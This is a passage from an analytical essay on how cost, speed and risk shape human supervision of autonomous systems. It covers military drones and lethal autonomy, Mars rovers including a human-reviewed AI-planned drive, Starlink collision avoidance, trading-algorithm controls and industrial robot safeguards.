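Army rules also limit how much a soldier's financial risk depends on the drone's price. Liability ordinarily can't exceed one month's base pay, according to the U.S. Army's *Financial Liability Investigations of Property Loss (FLIPL)*. A soldier who earns $3,000 a month would therefore usually owe no more for negligently losing a $300,000 drone than for losing a $3,000 one. If small drones go down more often, they could put more of the soldier's pay at risk.

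The July 2025 memo relaxed the property rules, and by February 2026 Colonel Ryan said that these investigations should no longer worry soldiers who fly small drones. The Army was still deciding whether to classify the drones as attritable, consumable, expendable or durable, though it planned to give every squad small attack drones by October. The change makes soldiers freer to risk a drone, but Ryan didn't suggest that they could pay less attention while flying it.

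A low price also reduces scrutiny after a crash. Williams found that records of military drone accidents were less detailed than those of crewed aircraft accidents, partly because most drones were much cheaper and didn't seem to warrant the same analysis. Cheap construction can also make crashes more likely. Williams notes that some drones are more vulnerable to rain because they have wooden propellers and poorer sealing against water to save money.

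Once losses are acceptable, CSET writes, commanders can stop asking whether they have enough aircraft for a problem and start asking how many to use. They can send waves of simple drones that force an enemy either to spend expensive missiles or to let the drones through. One-way attack drones are the extreme case, because their owners intend to lose them. The United States first used such drones in combat in early 2026, when a task force fired LUCAS drones in Iran (DroneXL (2026)). CSET considers random failures acceptable in an attritable system, but not a recurring fault that causes significant losses.

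None of this evidence measures how closely a pilot watches a cheap drone compared with an expensive one, only how readily people risk it.

### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon's Replicator program called for systems that were both cheap and autonomous. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field several thousand "attritable autonomous systems" within 18 to 24 months. They were meant to be reusable for three to five years, and their low replacement cost was a reason to buy them in large numbers. According to CSET, such a program needed autonomy so that one person could control many drones and the drones could survive jamming.

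Replicator moved slowly. Its former director said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" by mid-2025, with thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the delays to inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent home for the program, which Congress also criticized. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which focuses on larger, longer-range attack drones.

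Drone Dominance, a separate program, buys the small FPV drones. Officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that they intended to buy more than 200,000 by January 2028. The price per drone is supposed to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grow. These drones are cheaper than most of what Replicator was expected to buy, and their owners don't expect them back. Yet the program's first contest relied on human pilots, which suggests that a low replacement cost doesn't lead directly to autonomy.

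The administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, compared with $226 million the year before. But $53.6 billion of that depended on a separate budget bill that seemed increasingly unlikely to pass by September, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026). DAWG's director said all of its systems are classified, so the public can't tell how autonomous they are.

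The Pentagon also wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of November 30, 2026, sets deadlines of January 7 for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. That goal favors cheap drones, but an army can also win a cost exchange with hand-flown drones, as Ukraine has done by disabling tanks with FPV drones that cost a fraction as much.

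### Deciding whom to strike

A drone that gets lost may cost only its owner money, but one that attacks the wrong target can kill people. A mistaken attack by a cheaper drone isn't any less harmful, and the total harm may rise because the same budget pays for more attacks. If one strike in a thousand hit the wrong target, 30,000 one-way drones would hit about 30 wrong targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons makes no exception for cheap ones.

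Supporters of wider autonomy often want to keep a person in charge of strikes. Drake argues that human attention now limits how many attritable drones a force can use. He proposes that an operator tell a group of drones to search an area or investigate a track, that software handle navigation and coordination, and that the operator authorize each engagement. Fewer operators would then have to work near the front, where their radio signals expose them. Hinote and Ryan similarly expect swarms to let one person direct many drones.

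But authorizing a strike requires both time and a radio link. If 20 drones each found a possible target every ten minutes, their operator would have 30 seconds for each decision, even if they did nothing else. With the best display, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about that long and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Deciding whether to attack is a different task but is unlikely to be easier.

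An operator can control many drones at once and still approve every attack, as long as they aren't overloaded. But if the enemy jams the link, nobody can approve anything. Unless the operator chose the target before losing contact, the drone must choose it or give up the attack. The argument from jamming therefore goes further than Drake's proposal, because it gives commanders a reason to let drones select targets themselves. An early Associated Press report on Replicator raised this possibility in its headline, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023).

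CSET warns that autonomous drones could fail in unfamiliar surroundings or escalate a conflict by accident. It argues that if operators can't easily adjust a drone's behavior after launch, the Pentagon should either develop and test the drone's autonomy thoroughly or favor non-lethal missions.

Controlling several drones from one station can also cause errors that a pilot with a single aircraft wouldn't make. In an accident that Williams describes, a crew sent a damaged Shadow a command to shut down its engine after landing, but the drone's broken antenna couldn't receive it. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The software still held the undelivered command and sent it to the second drone, causing it to crash too. With armed drones, a similar error could send an attack order to the wrong aircraft.

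Drones can do some useful work without deciding whom to attack. CSET suggests that they could detect objects, jam enemy radars or act as decoys, and could keep doing so where jamming would stop a remotely piloted aircraft. The main risk in flying an unarmed decoy over open water is losing the decoy, so a low price is a much better reason to let it fly unsupervised than it would be for an armed drone.

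## Spacecraft: flagship missions, small satellites and large fleets

Operators seem most likely to withhold autonomy because of a machine's cost in planetary exploration, where one spacecraft can cost billions of dollars and nobody can repair it. There is some evidence that they do. But the most expensive missions also rely on autonomy at their most dangerous moments, and NASA has given its Perseverance rover more autonomy over the years even though the rover is no cheaper to replace.

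### Proven software that missions leave out

*Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), a white paper by NASA and university researchers, reports that NASA doesn't regularly use autonomous functions that have already worked in space, either on "flagship" missions, its largest, or on "competed" missions, which teams propose against each other, usually under a cost cap. These functions had worked on Mars rovers, on the comet missions Deep Impact and Stardust, and on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that discarded cloudy pictures by itself. NASA's Remote Agent software also met all its goals in two trials in space, lasting 18 and 6 hours, but never entered routine use on science missions.

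The paper mostly blames institutions. Engineers can test a new camera in a laboratory and add it to a spacecraft without changing much else, but software that plans a spacecraft's activities affects its whole design and operation, so a project can't easily adopt it in small steps. NASA's divisions also had little incentive to develop such software together. Teams competing for a mission tend to propose software that has flown before, because anything else looks risky, even if it would make the mission safer. A 1980 report to NASA by a group under Carl Sagan had already called the agency's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative".

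Amini and colleagues advocate autonomy and want NASA to reward missions that use it. They assume missions could run 20% more efficiently and calculate that this would have freed $480 million over ten years. They don't count how often missions use each function or compare expensive missions with cheap ones. The caution they describe could come from the price of the spacecraft, the value of its science or the fear of blame. Their point about competition doesn't depend on the spacecraft's price, since a team that proposes unfamiliar software may lose the competition before any spacecraft is built.

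### When events are faster than signals

Amini and colleagues also explain that a spacecraft has to decide for itself when events are too fast for people on Earth to respond and too uncertain to plan for. To control a spacecraft from Earth, people must receive its data, work out what is happening, choose a response and send commands back. They can stay in control if events unfold more slowly than this loop. If events are faster but predictable, they can write the commands in advance.

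Deep Impact had to hit a comet about 7 kilometers wide at 10 kilometers per second. Nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so the spacecraft steered itself into the collision. A Mars landing takes about seven minutes, which is less than the average time for a signal to reach Earth. By the time controllers learn that the descent has begun, the rover has usually landed or crashed. Perseverance therefore had to land itself, even though it cost more than $2 billion.

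Gaps in contact can also slow the loop between a spacecraft and its controllers. One proposed Mercury lander would have no contact with Earth for six weeks at a time. Many spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering a "safe mode", suspending their work until controllers send instructions. After one such fault, the asteroid probe Dawn lost four days of thrust and reached its first planned orbit around Ceres 26 days late. The basic rule treats supervision as an hourly expense, which for a spacecraft can include lost mission time as well as wages.

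Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, cost about $80 million to build, much less than the rover. NASA built it as a technology demonstration and planned at most five flights. People chose each route, but the helicopter flew itself because it needed constant steering corrections that couldn't wait for a signal from Earth. Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that NASA plans to send to Saturn's moon Titan at a cost of more than $3 billion, will have to fly itself for the same reason.

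Ingenuity's low price therefore doesn't explain its autonomy, but it does help explain why NASA was willing to fly a helicopter that might crash on its first flight, and to keep flying it over harder terrain after it had met its goals. Ingenuity made 72 flights before a hard landing damaged its rotor blades in January 2024.

### How rover teams came to trust software

Operators have more choice about whether to automate tasks that can wait for a signal, such as deciding which rocks to examine. NASA's rovers now use a program called AEGIS for some of these decisions. NASA first sent it to Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years into a mission planned for 90 Martian days. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) explains that NASA sometimes tests autonomy after a mission has achieved its main goals, when the team is more willing to accept risk. Replacing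 the rover would have cost just as much by then, but the team had less science left to lose and could already call the mission a success. The timing therefore fits concern about mission loss or accountability better than concern about replacement cost.

Operators gave AEGIS authority gradually. They let it work through more and more of the steps in planning an observation without carrying it out. This allowed them to check its choices at little risk before they let it act.

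The Curiosity rover has routinely used AEGIS software since May 2016 to aim a laser instrument that measures the composition of rocks. According to Amini and colleagues, AEGIS hit the preferred type of rock over 93% of the time, compared with 24% for aiming without knowing what is there. A geologist might choose as well, but would have to wait for the rover's picture to reach Earth. A bad choice usually wastes only a measurement, so this success rate is weak evidence for trusting software with tasks that could wreck the rover.

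For driving, which is one of those tasks, the rover teams rely on a hard limit. While Curiosity drives, its software checks the rover's condition eight times a second and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. At its top speed of about 4 centimeters per second, the rover moves only half a centimeter between checks. Operators can therefore let it drive unwatched, at least where trouble shows up in the measurements before it becomes serious.

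Later rovers drive themselves much more. Perseverance has used its AutoNav navigation system for more than 90% of its total distance, while Spirit and Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5%, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Perseverance cost several times as much as either of them, so if cost alone determined autonomy, it would drive itself less. The difference probably comes mostly from better technology, because Perseverance can map hazards while driving at or near its top speed.

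Perseverance's daily schedule is an even better test, because the rover stayed the same while its autonomy increased. For more than two years after the landing in February 2021, people on Earth fixed the time of every activity. They couldn't predict exactly how long each one would take or how much energy it would use, so they left generous margins. On Curiosity, which worked the same way, activities used an average of 28% less than their allowance (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*).

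On October 5, 2023, the On Board Planner software took over the timing of the Perseverance rover's activities. People now send the rover a list of activities with priorities, time windows and energy limits. If one activity finishes early, the planner can start the next one or put the rover to sleep to save energy. It revises the schedule an average of 16 times a day (Chien, *Trusted AI on Mars*, 2026). The rover's idle time has fallen significantly (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026), and its science productivity has risen by more than 10% (Aerospace America, *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity*, 2026).

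Before handing over control to Perseverance's planner, engineers tested its first release against 154 requirements, mostly in a simulation that ran six times faster than real time. They also tried it on a nearly identical rover on Earth. They did most of this testing after Perseverance had been working on Mars for over a year, so they could build tests by adapting plans the rover had already carried out. They introduced the planner in two phases. The first release only saved energy for later days, and the second was meant to spend the saved energy on optional activities.

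The main change in October 2023 was that engineers had better evidence that the planner would rarely fail, which means a lower p in the basic rule. The rover's replacement cost hadn't dropped, but losing the rover may have set the mission back slightly less because it had already done much of its planned work. Most of these accounts come from JPL engineers who worked on the planner, so they may overstate its benefits, but they are good evidence of what it took to get the software accepted.

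A high price can even be a reason to grant autonomy. If a $2.5 billion rover works for ten years, each day costs nearly $700,000, so autonomy software that raises productivity by 10% is worth about $70,000 a day. The same software would be worth much less on a cheap rover.

### Who checked the AI-planned drives

In December 2025, JPL had an AI model choose Perseverance's waypoints for two drives. The model had less freedom than the On Board Planner.

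| Software | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Chooses a rock and aims an instrument at it | Specify what kinds of rock they want |
| AutoNav | Steers between waypoints | Choose the waypoints |
| On Board Planner | Decides when each activity happens | Choose the activities, priorities and limits |
| AI model in December 2025 | Proposes waypoints | Check and change the route before sending it |

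The model, Anthropic's Claude, analyzed orbital images and terrain slope data, joined ten-meter segments into a route, and then checked and revised its own work. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, then reviewed the plans and made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images, which the model didn't have, showed sand ripples more clearly, so the rover drivers divided the route more finely there.

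NASA JPL announced that the model had created the route "without the input of human route planners", but according to Anthropic that was true only of the draft. People approved the whole route before the rover drove it, covering 210 meters on the first day and 246 meters on the second. The rover could also use AutoNav to help it steer around obstacles.

The engineers expect the model to halve their route-planning time without giving it any authority over the rover. Two successful drives are far too few to justify dropping the review. To be 95% confident that fewer than one drive in a hundred would go wrong, JPL would need about 300 drives without a failure, counting any mistake that reviewers corrected as a failure.

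Supervising a spacecraft that makes more of its own decisions could take just as much work. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) sets out procedures for an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. People would supervise the spacecraft before and after a flyby, when they have time to think. Beforehand, scientists would rank their goals and simulate many ways the spacecraft might pursue them, changing the goals if some simulations ended badly. Afterwards, engineers would reconstruct what the spacecraft did and why. If it had stopped mapping Triton to photograph a plume, for example, they would need to distinguish that decision from a camera fault.

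### Small satellites

Cheap satellites are a natural place to test autonomy. IPEX, a satellite small enough to hold in one hand, ran its own observations for a year. But ASTERIA, a small space telescope, tested its new autonomy software only in its extended mission, as Opportunity did with AEGIS. ASTERIA's operators apparently wanted to finish the main mission first, even though the spacecraft cost a tiny fraction of what a Mars rover does.

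Large fleets create a different pressure, which is staffing. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) reports that traditional commanding no longer worked for Planet, which has a fleet of small Earth-imaging satellites, and presumably no longer worked for SpaceX's Starlink. Traditionally, each spacecraft had a control room of operators. With even five people per satellite, a fleet of 10,000 would need 50,000 people.

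### Starlink's avoidance maneuvers

Starlink satellites, which provide internet access, dodge other objects without a person approving each maneuver. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that they made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026. A satellite moves if the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that SpaceX gives as the industry standard.

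If a person spent 30 minutes on each maneuver, 1,138 maneuvers a day would take about 570 hours of work. That would fill 71 eight-hour shifts a day and require about 100 full-time employees, allowing for weekends off. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $10 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per satellite, which SpaceX could probably afford. Fleet size therefore explains why SpaceX can't have a control room for each satellite, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody approves each maneuver.

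Speed doesn't fully explain it either. Signals reach these satellites in milliseconds, and the military's routine screening for possible collisions runs every eight hours, so a person would often have time to decide. But some warnings arrive late. SpaceX counted 22 cases in which a satellite didn't reduce a collision risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. Nineteen involved late or poor predictions of where the other object would be, and three followed an outage of the website that distributes warnings. A human reviewer would have had the same bad data and even less time to act.

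A satellite's low price matters more when the cost of a review is compared with what it could save. Hugh Lewis, an expert on space sustainability, estimates that a maneuver leaves a collision risk of about one in a million (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). Suppose a 30-minute review costing $25 could remove all of that risk. It would save the owner of a $1 million satellite an average of $1, and the owner of a $1 billion space telescope an average of $1,000. An owner who cared only about the spacecraft would therefore review the telescope's maneuvers but not the satellite's. In practice a review would remove much less of the risk, so reviewing a cheap satellite's maneuvers would be even less worthwhile.

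This calculation leaves out the damage to others. A collision could destroy another operator's satellite and scatter debris that endangers other spacecraft at nearby altitudes. If a collision did more than $25 million of damage and SpaceX had to pay for all of it, the perfect review would pay for itself.

SpaceX owns more than 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 working spacecraft in orbit, so it would bear an unusually large share of the harm from debris. This gives it a good reason to be careful, largely regardless of the price of one satellite. The law adds less pressure, because a 1972 treaty makes the launching country, not the company, liable to other countries for damage a satellite causes in space, and only if someone was at fault.

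SpaceX mostly exercises caution by setting a strict threshold for maneuvers instead of requiring human approval. Automation helps make this practical, since a company that paid $25 to review each maneuver would have a reason to make fewer of them. SpaceX also usually moves its own satellites instead of asking other operators to move theirs. In six months, Starlink satellites maneuvered 1,809 times to avoid one Chinese satellite, while other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times outside special agreements.

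Low replacement costs can also make a fleet safer for others. SpaceX says it removes satellites from orbit when long-term trends suggest they may become unreliable, even though many would never have failed. The owner of a unique, expensive satellite would be much more tempted to keep using it until something broke.

A fleet can accumulate a serious risk of collision even if each maneuver is very safe. Lewis estimates that a million maneuvers would lead to one collision on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. Pultarova reports that Starlink could reach a lifetime total of a million maneuvers by June 2027. Lewis's estimate may be too high, since SpaceX starts maneuvering when the chance of a collision is only 0.3 in a million. If that much risk remained after each maneuver, the chance of at least one collision in a million maneuvers would be 26%. But these probabilities are unreliable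 because changes in air drag make satellites' paths hard to predict.

Having people approve each maneuver would hardly reduce this accumulated risk. Lewis recommends keeping different companies' fleets at separate altitudes, which would put a hard limit on how often their satellites could meet. However, the first company to occupy an altitude could then keep everyone else out.

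## Trading algorithms and industrial robots: limits in place of watching

Trading firms and factories routinely let machines act without anyone approving each step. Instead, they set hard limits on the machines and supervise those limits more closely than the individual actions. The price of the machines explains little of this, and would by itself justify hardly any supervision. A trading program costs almost nothing to stop and restart, but a faulty one can lose its owner's capital in minutes. A robot arm might cost $50,000, much less than a serious injury or a long production stoppage.

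Limiting the size of each mistake makes checking less worthwhile, as with the drone confined to a safer area. Suppose one order in 100,000 is wrong and the firm loses the full value of that order. If orders can be as large as $100 million, a perfect check is worth up to $1,000 per order. If software rejects anything above $50,000, the same check is worth at most 50 cents, less than the 83 cents it costs to have a $50-an-hour reviewer spend a minute on it.

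### From the program to the exchange

A trading program chooses what to buy or sell, when, how much and at what price. Before each order leaves the firm, other software compares it with preset limits. A price check rejects an offer to buy far above the market price, and a size check rejects an order for too many shares or too much money. A credit or capital check adds the order to what the firm or its customer already has at risk and rejects the order if the total is too high. Position limits do the same for holdings of a single security. These pre-trade checks take a tiny fraction of a second.

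After that, people watch for alerts about the program's orders, trades and losses. If something looks wrong, they can use a kill switch, which cancels all unfilled orders. Someone must still sell any shares the program has already bought, possibly at a large loss, so stopping a program is free only if it happens early enough.

### What the US and EU rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The EU's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm is RTS 6, a technical standard set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept a copy of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

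| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves the firm | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates | Block orders with an unreasonable price, value or volume; limit the number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| During trading | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor all algorithmic trading live; generate alerts within five seconds of an event |
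| In an emergency | No kill switch specified | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| Every year | Review the controls; the chief executive certifies that they comply | Carry out a self-assessment, which senior management approves |

Neither rule requires a person to approve each order. Under RTS 6, people become involved again when a limit stops an order or a strategy. If a limit on repeated executions disables a strategy, only a designated employee may turn it back on. A firm can submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorize it.

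RTS 6 also requires live monitoring by the trader in charge of the algorithm and by risk staff who don't report to that trader. Limits therefore replace the approval of individual orders, but not all supervision.

The alert must appear within five seconds, and the human response must follow "as soon as possible". A program that sends 100 orders a second, each for $50,000, can send $25 million of orders before the alert appears and another $150 million if the trader takes 30 seconds to react. Firms need automatic limits mainly because people react too slowly, as the necessity explanation predicts.

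Having a trader approve each order doesn't exempt a firm from the EU rules, so the firm must still keep its automatic limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that the trading is still algorithmic if a program determined the price, quantity or timing.

Firms choose their own numbers for most of these limits. RTS 6 requires them to base market and credit risk limits on factors that include their capital, trading strategy, experience and risk tolerance, but not the cost of the program.

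The US certification makes the chief executive responsible for the system of limits, though not for each order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification. A chief executive who must sign it has the same reason to care about the limits whether the program cost $1,000 or $10 million.

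### What regulators found firms doing

For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm.

Firms did less well at staffing the controls and assigning responsibility for them. Some hadn't clearly defined who owned the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how the controls worked. At some firms, a few employees had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA asked two of the ten firms to formally attest that improvements would follow, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

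Firms introduced new algorithms in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many also reviewed a well-established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in another market. This makes sense under the basic rule, because a good record in one market is weak evidence of a low failure rate in another. Small trades limit what the firm can lose while it learns how often the algorithm fails.

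ESMA was less positive. It drew on a 2024 review by national regulators, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices were often inconsistent and "not always robust". The two reviews covered different firms, so they don't necessarily conflict. The FCA looked only at specialists in algorithmic trading and began with the firms' self-assessments.

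Neither review reports how many bad orders the limits stopped. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered, but a count of blocked orders would omit the errors that got through.

### Limits that were too loose

A limit offers little protection if it is far above any normal order. The investment firm Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal 63 days of trading. It set limits of 25 million shares for some other strategies, then cut those limits to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, with two stocks briefly falling by 99%.

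Merrill Lynch paid a $12.5 million penalty, or at most about $830,000 per disruption, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the firm had violated the requirement for yearly certification by its chief executive in 2013 and 2014.

Firms have a reason to set limits too high, because tight limits sometimes block profitable orders and traders complain. Loose limits do damage only when a rare error occurs, and other investors may bear part of it. ESMA therefore wants risk and compliance staff to help set the limits instead of leaving them to traders.

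An error at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2022 got past several layers of protection. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created a basket worth $444 billion. The order system raised 711 alerts but displayed only 18 at a time. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the system let the trader dismiss without reading them all.

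The FCA found that the firm's controls stopped $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The PRA, which regulates the UK's largest banks and investment firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have blocked the whole order, but the London desk, unlike its New York counterpart, did not have one.

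Live monitoring failed too. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, didn't react to 284 alerts about orders above the maximum size. The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

That was less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm, because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave a person time to step in. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

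The soft blocks at Citigroup worked much like the approval requests in Yan's experiment, where people often approved actions they had meant to prevent. A soft block helps only if someone takes it seriously or checks the overrides later. Until July 2025, TD Securities had no adequate system for recording and reviewing its traders' overrides, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. Nasdaq Texas fined the firm $85,000.

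FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the firm allowed some prices to differ from the market by 5%. The exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3%.

### Losses that add up below the limit

The 50-cent calculation was based on mistakes happening one at a time. But a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times without placing any unusually large order, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

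Firms often split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders to avoid moving the price. ESMA warns that limits on each child order aren't enough, because a program stuck in a loop could keep sending them after it has filled the parent order. Firms should therefore also limit the parent order and keep a running total of its child orders. In the earlier example, a program sending 100 orders a second for $50,000 each would never exceed the $50,000 limit, but a $2 million limit on the running total would stop it in 0.4 seconds.

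A running total can miss slower changes. Firms must test an algorithm again after any material change, but ESMA notes that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A program that retrains itself on new market data could change in the same way, with each version differing only slightly from the last, until it behaves quite differently from the version the firm approved. Someone has to compare the current version with the approved one from time to time, not just with the previous day's.

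### Fences, distance and force

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is about protecting people. Its second part, ISO (2025), covers robots together with their tools, workpieces and surrounding machinery. Whoever installs a robot must first assess how it could hurt someone and then choose safeguards. In the standard's example, a small payload such as a hot metal bolt can be more harmful than a large one such as a box of paper tissues. The standard leaves the owner to decide how much to spend on protecting the robot and its output.

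The 2025 edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because whether a robot can safely share a space with people depends on how it is used. For example, an arm that is safe when handing someone a sponge may be dangerous when holding a knife.

The traditional safeguard for an industrial robot is a fence with a switch on the gate. Opening the gate stops the robot. Someone might still be inside when the gate closes, so closing it shouldn't be enough to restart the robot. A worker normally has to press a reset button outside the fence. Behind the fence, the robot can run at full speed with nobody watching it.

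Speed-and-separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors that slow or stop the robot when someone comes too close. The robot must be able to stop before the person reaches it, so the minimum distance is roughly

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + a margin for error

Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 meters per second. Suppose the robot moves at 1 meter per second, its sensors take 0.1 seconds to react, and it then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 meters to stop. In that half second the person walks 0.8 meters, and the robot moves 0.1 meters before it starts braking. Adding the 0.2-meter stopping distance and a 0.2-meter margin gives a minimum distance of 1.3 meters. If the robot slows to a quarter of that speed and can stop in 0.1 seconds, a person can safely come within about 0.56 meters. Nobody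 has to watch for people approaching, but the robot gets less done whenever they are near.

The third method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. The acceptable force depends on the part of the body and on whether the person can pull away. A 2016 technical specification, most of which is now part of the standard, allowed a steady force of about 140 newtons on a trapped hand but only 65 on the face. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition of the standard's first part adds a test of the maximum force that robots in one of its two safety classes can exert.

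A force limit can keep a robot from bruising people, but it doesn't protect the product. The robot can still glue the wrong part onto a thousand phones, so its owner may have it supervised to catch such errors.

### When robots injure people

Fences protect workers least when someone has a reason to go inside. According to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual, many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In more than three quarters of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, in many cases during maintenance.

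These records don't include how many hours people spent near robots, so they can't give the risk per hour. Maintenance probably takes up a small part of a robot's working life, which would make the risk per hour of maintenance high. But few people are near a fenced robot during production, so even a badly designed one would rarely hurt anyone then.

ISO requires safeguards for people during programming, maintenance and repair as well as normal operation. A worker who programs a robot from inside the fence usually carries a switch with three positions. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes the switch in panic. In this mode, the robot normally moves at no more than 25 centimeters per second. Workers are supposed to cut the power for maintenance that doesn't require the robot to move.

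Once someone is within reach, a robot that was running unwatched a minute earlier can't move without a person's continuous permission, even though its price and abilities haven't changed. This is strong evidence that the rules base supervision on danger to people. It is weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because workers in a hurry sometimes bypass safety switches.

### Machines left running overnight

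Robots also load parts into computer-controlled machine tools. Some shops leave these running overnight with nobody in the building, a practice called "lights-out" machining. The Japanese company FANUC runs factories where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision.

Lights-out machining, in which machines run unattended, helps separate the effect of a machine's price from the effect of its task's value. A shop may run the same $300,000 machine unattended on some jobs and with an operator beside it on others, so the machine's price can't explain the difference in supervision.

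The usual advice to shops is to run proven, repetitive jobs at night, in materials that cut predictably, and to keep first runs and difficult cuts for staffed shifts. This advice mostly concerns the chance of failure. No systematic survey appears to have tested whether shops also keep expensive parts for the day, but the basic rule suggests that they should.

Suppose an operator costs $500 for a ten-hour night, there is a 2% chance that a fault will ruin the night's work, and the operator would prevent 80% of such faults. Supervision then saves money on average if a fault would cost more than $31,250.

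| Overnight job | Value of the night's work | Worth of supervision | With $20,000 of damage to the machine as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fittings at $5 each | $1,000 | $16 | $336 |
| One aircraft part | $40,000 | $640 | $960 |

Damage to the machine adds $320 in both rows, which makes supervision more valuable but gives the shop no reason to treat the two jobs differently. If one operator looked after five machines, supervision would cost $100 per machine, and the risk of machine damage alone would justify it, even for the fittings.

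Hard limits can change this. Many machine tools can protect themselves by stopping if the cutting force rises too high. They can also measure each finished part with a probe and stop after the first bad one, so a fault that would have ruined 200 fittings ruins one, at a cost of $5. If the probe checks only every twentieth part, a worn tool could spoil up to 20 fittings, worth $100, before the machine stops.

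The probe is much less useful for the aircraft part, because by the time it finds a mistake, the shop may already have lost the full $40,000. The shop can't divide a single part the way a trading firm can split a large order into small ones and limit the total. It can measure the part between cuts, which helps if the error is still small enough to correct. Otherwise, it must prevent the fault, and paying for an operator may be worthwhile.

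Even a survey finding that shops machine costly parts during the day wouldn't show why, because costly parts also tend to be complicated and made in small numbers, which gives shops less evidence that the program works. A better comparison would use the same final cut on the same material, on parts that differ only in how much earlier work has gone into them. If shops run that cut at night when the part has cost $200 so far, but move it to the day shift when it has cost $20,000, the value of the work explains the choice.

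## AI agents: usage records and what their users say

Users of AI coding agents are now moving from approving individual actions themselves to letting software approve them, as trading firms did years ago. This shift has left unusually detailed records because a program that asks for permission can also log the answer. But the logs don't record why people approved an action, and most of them belong to companies that sell agents.

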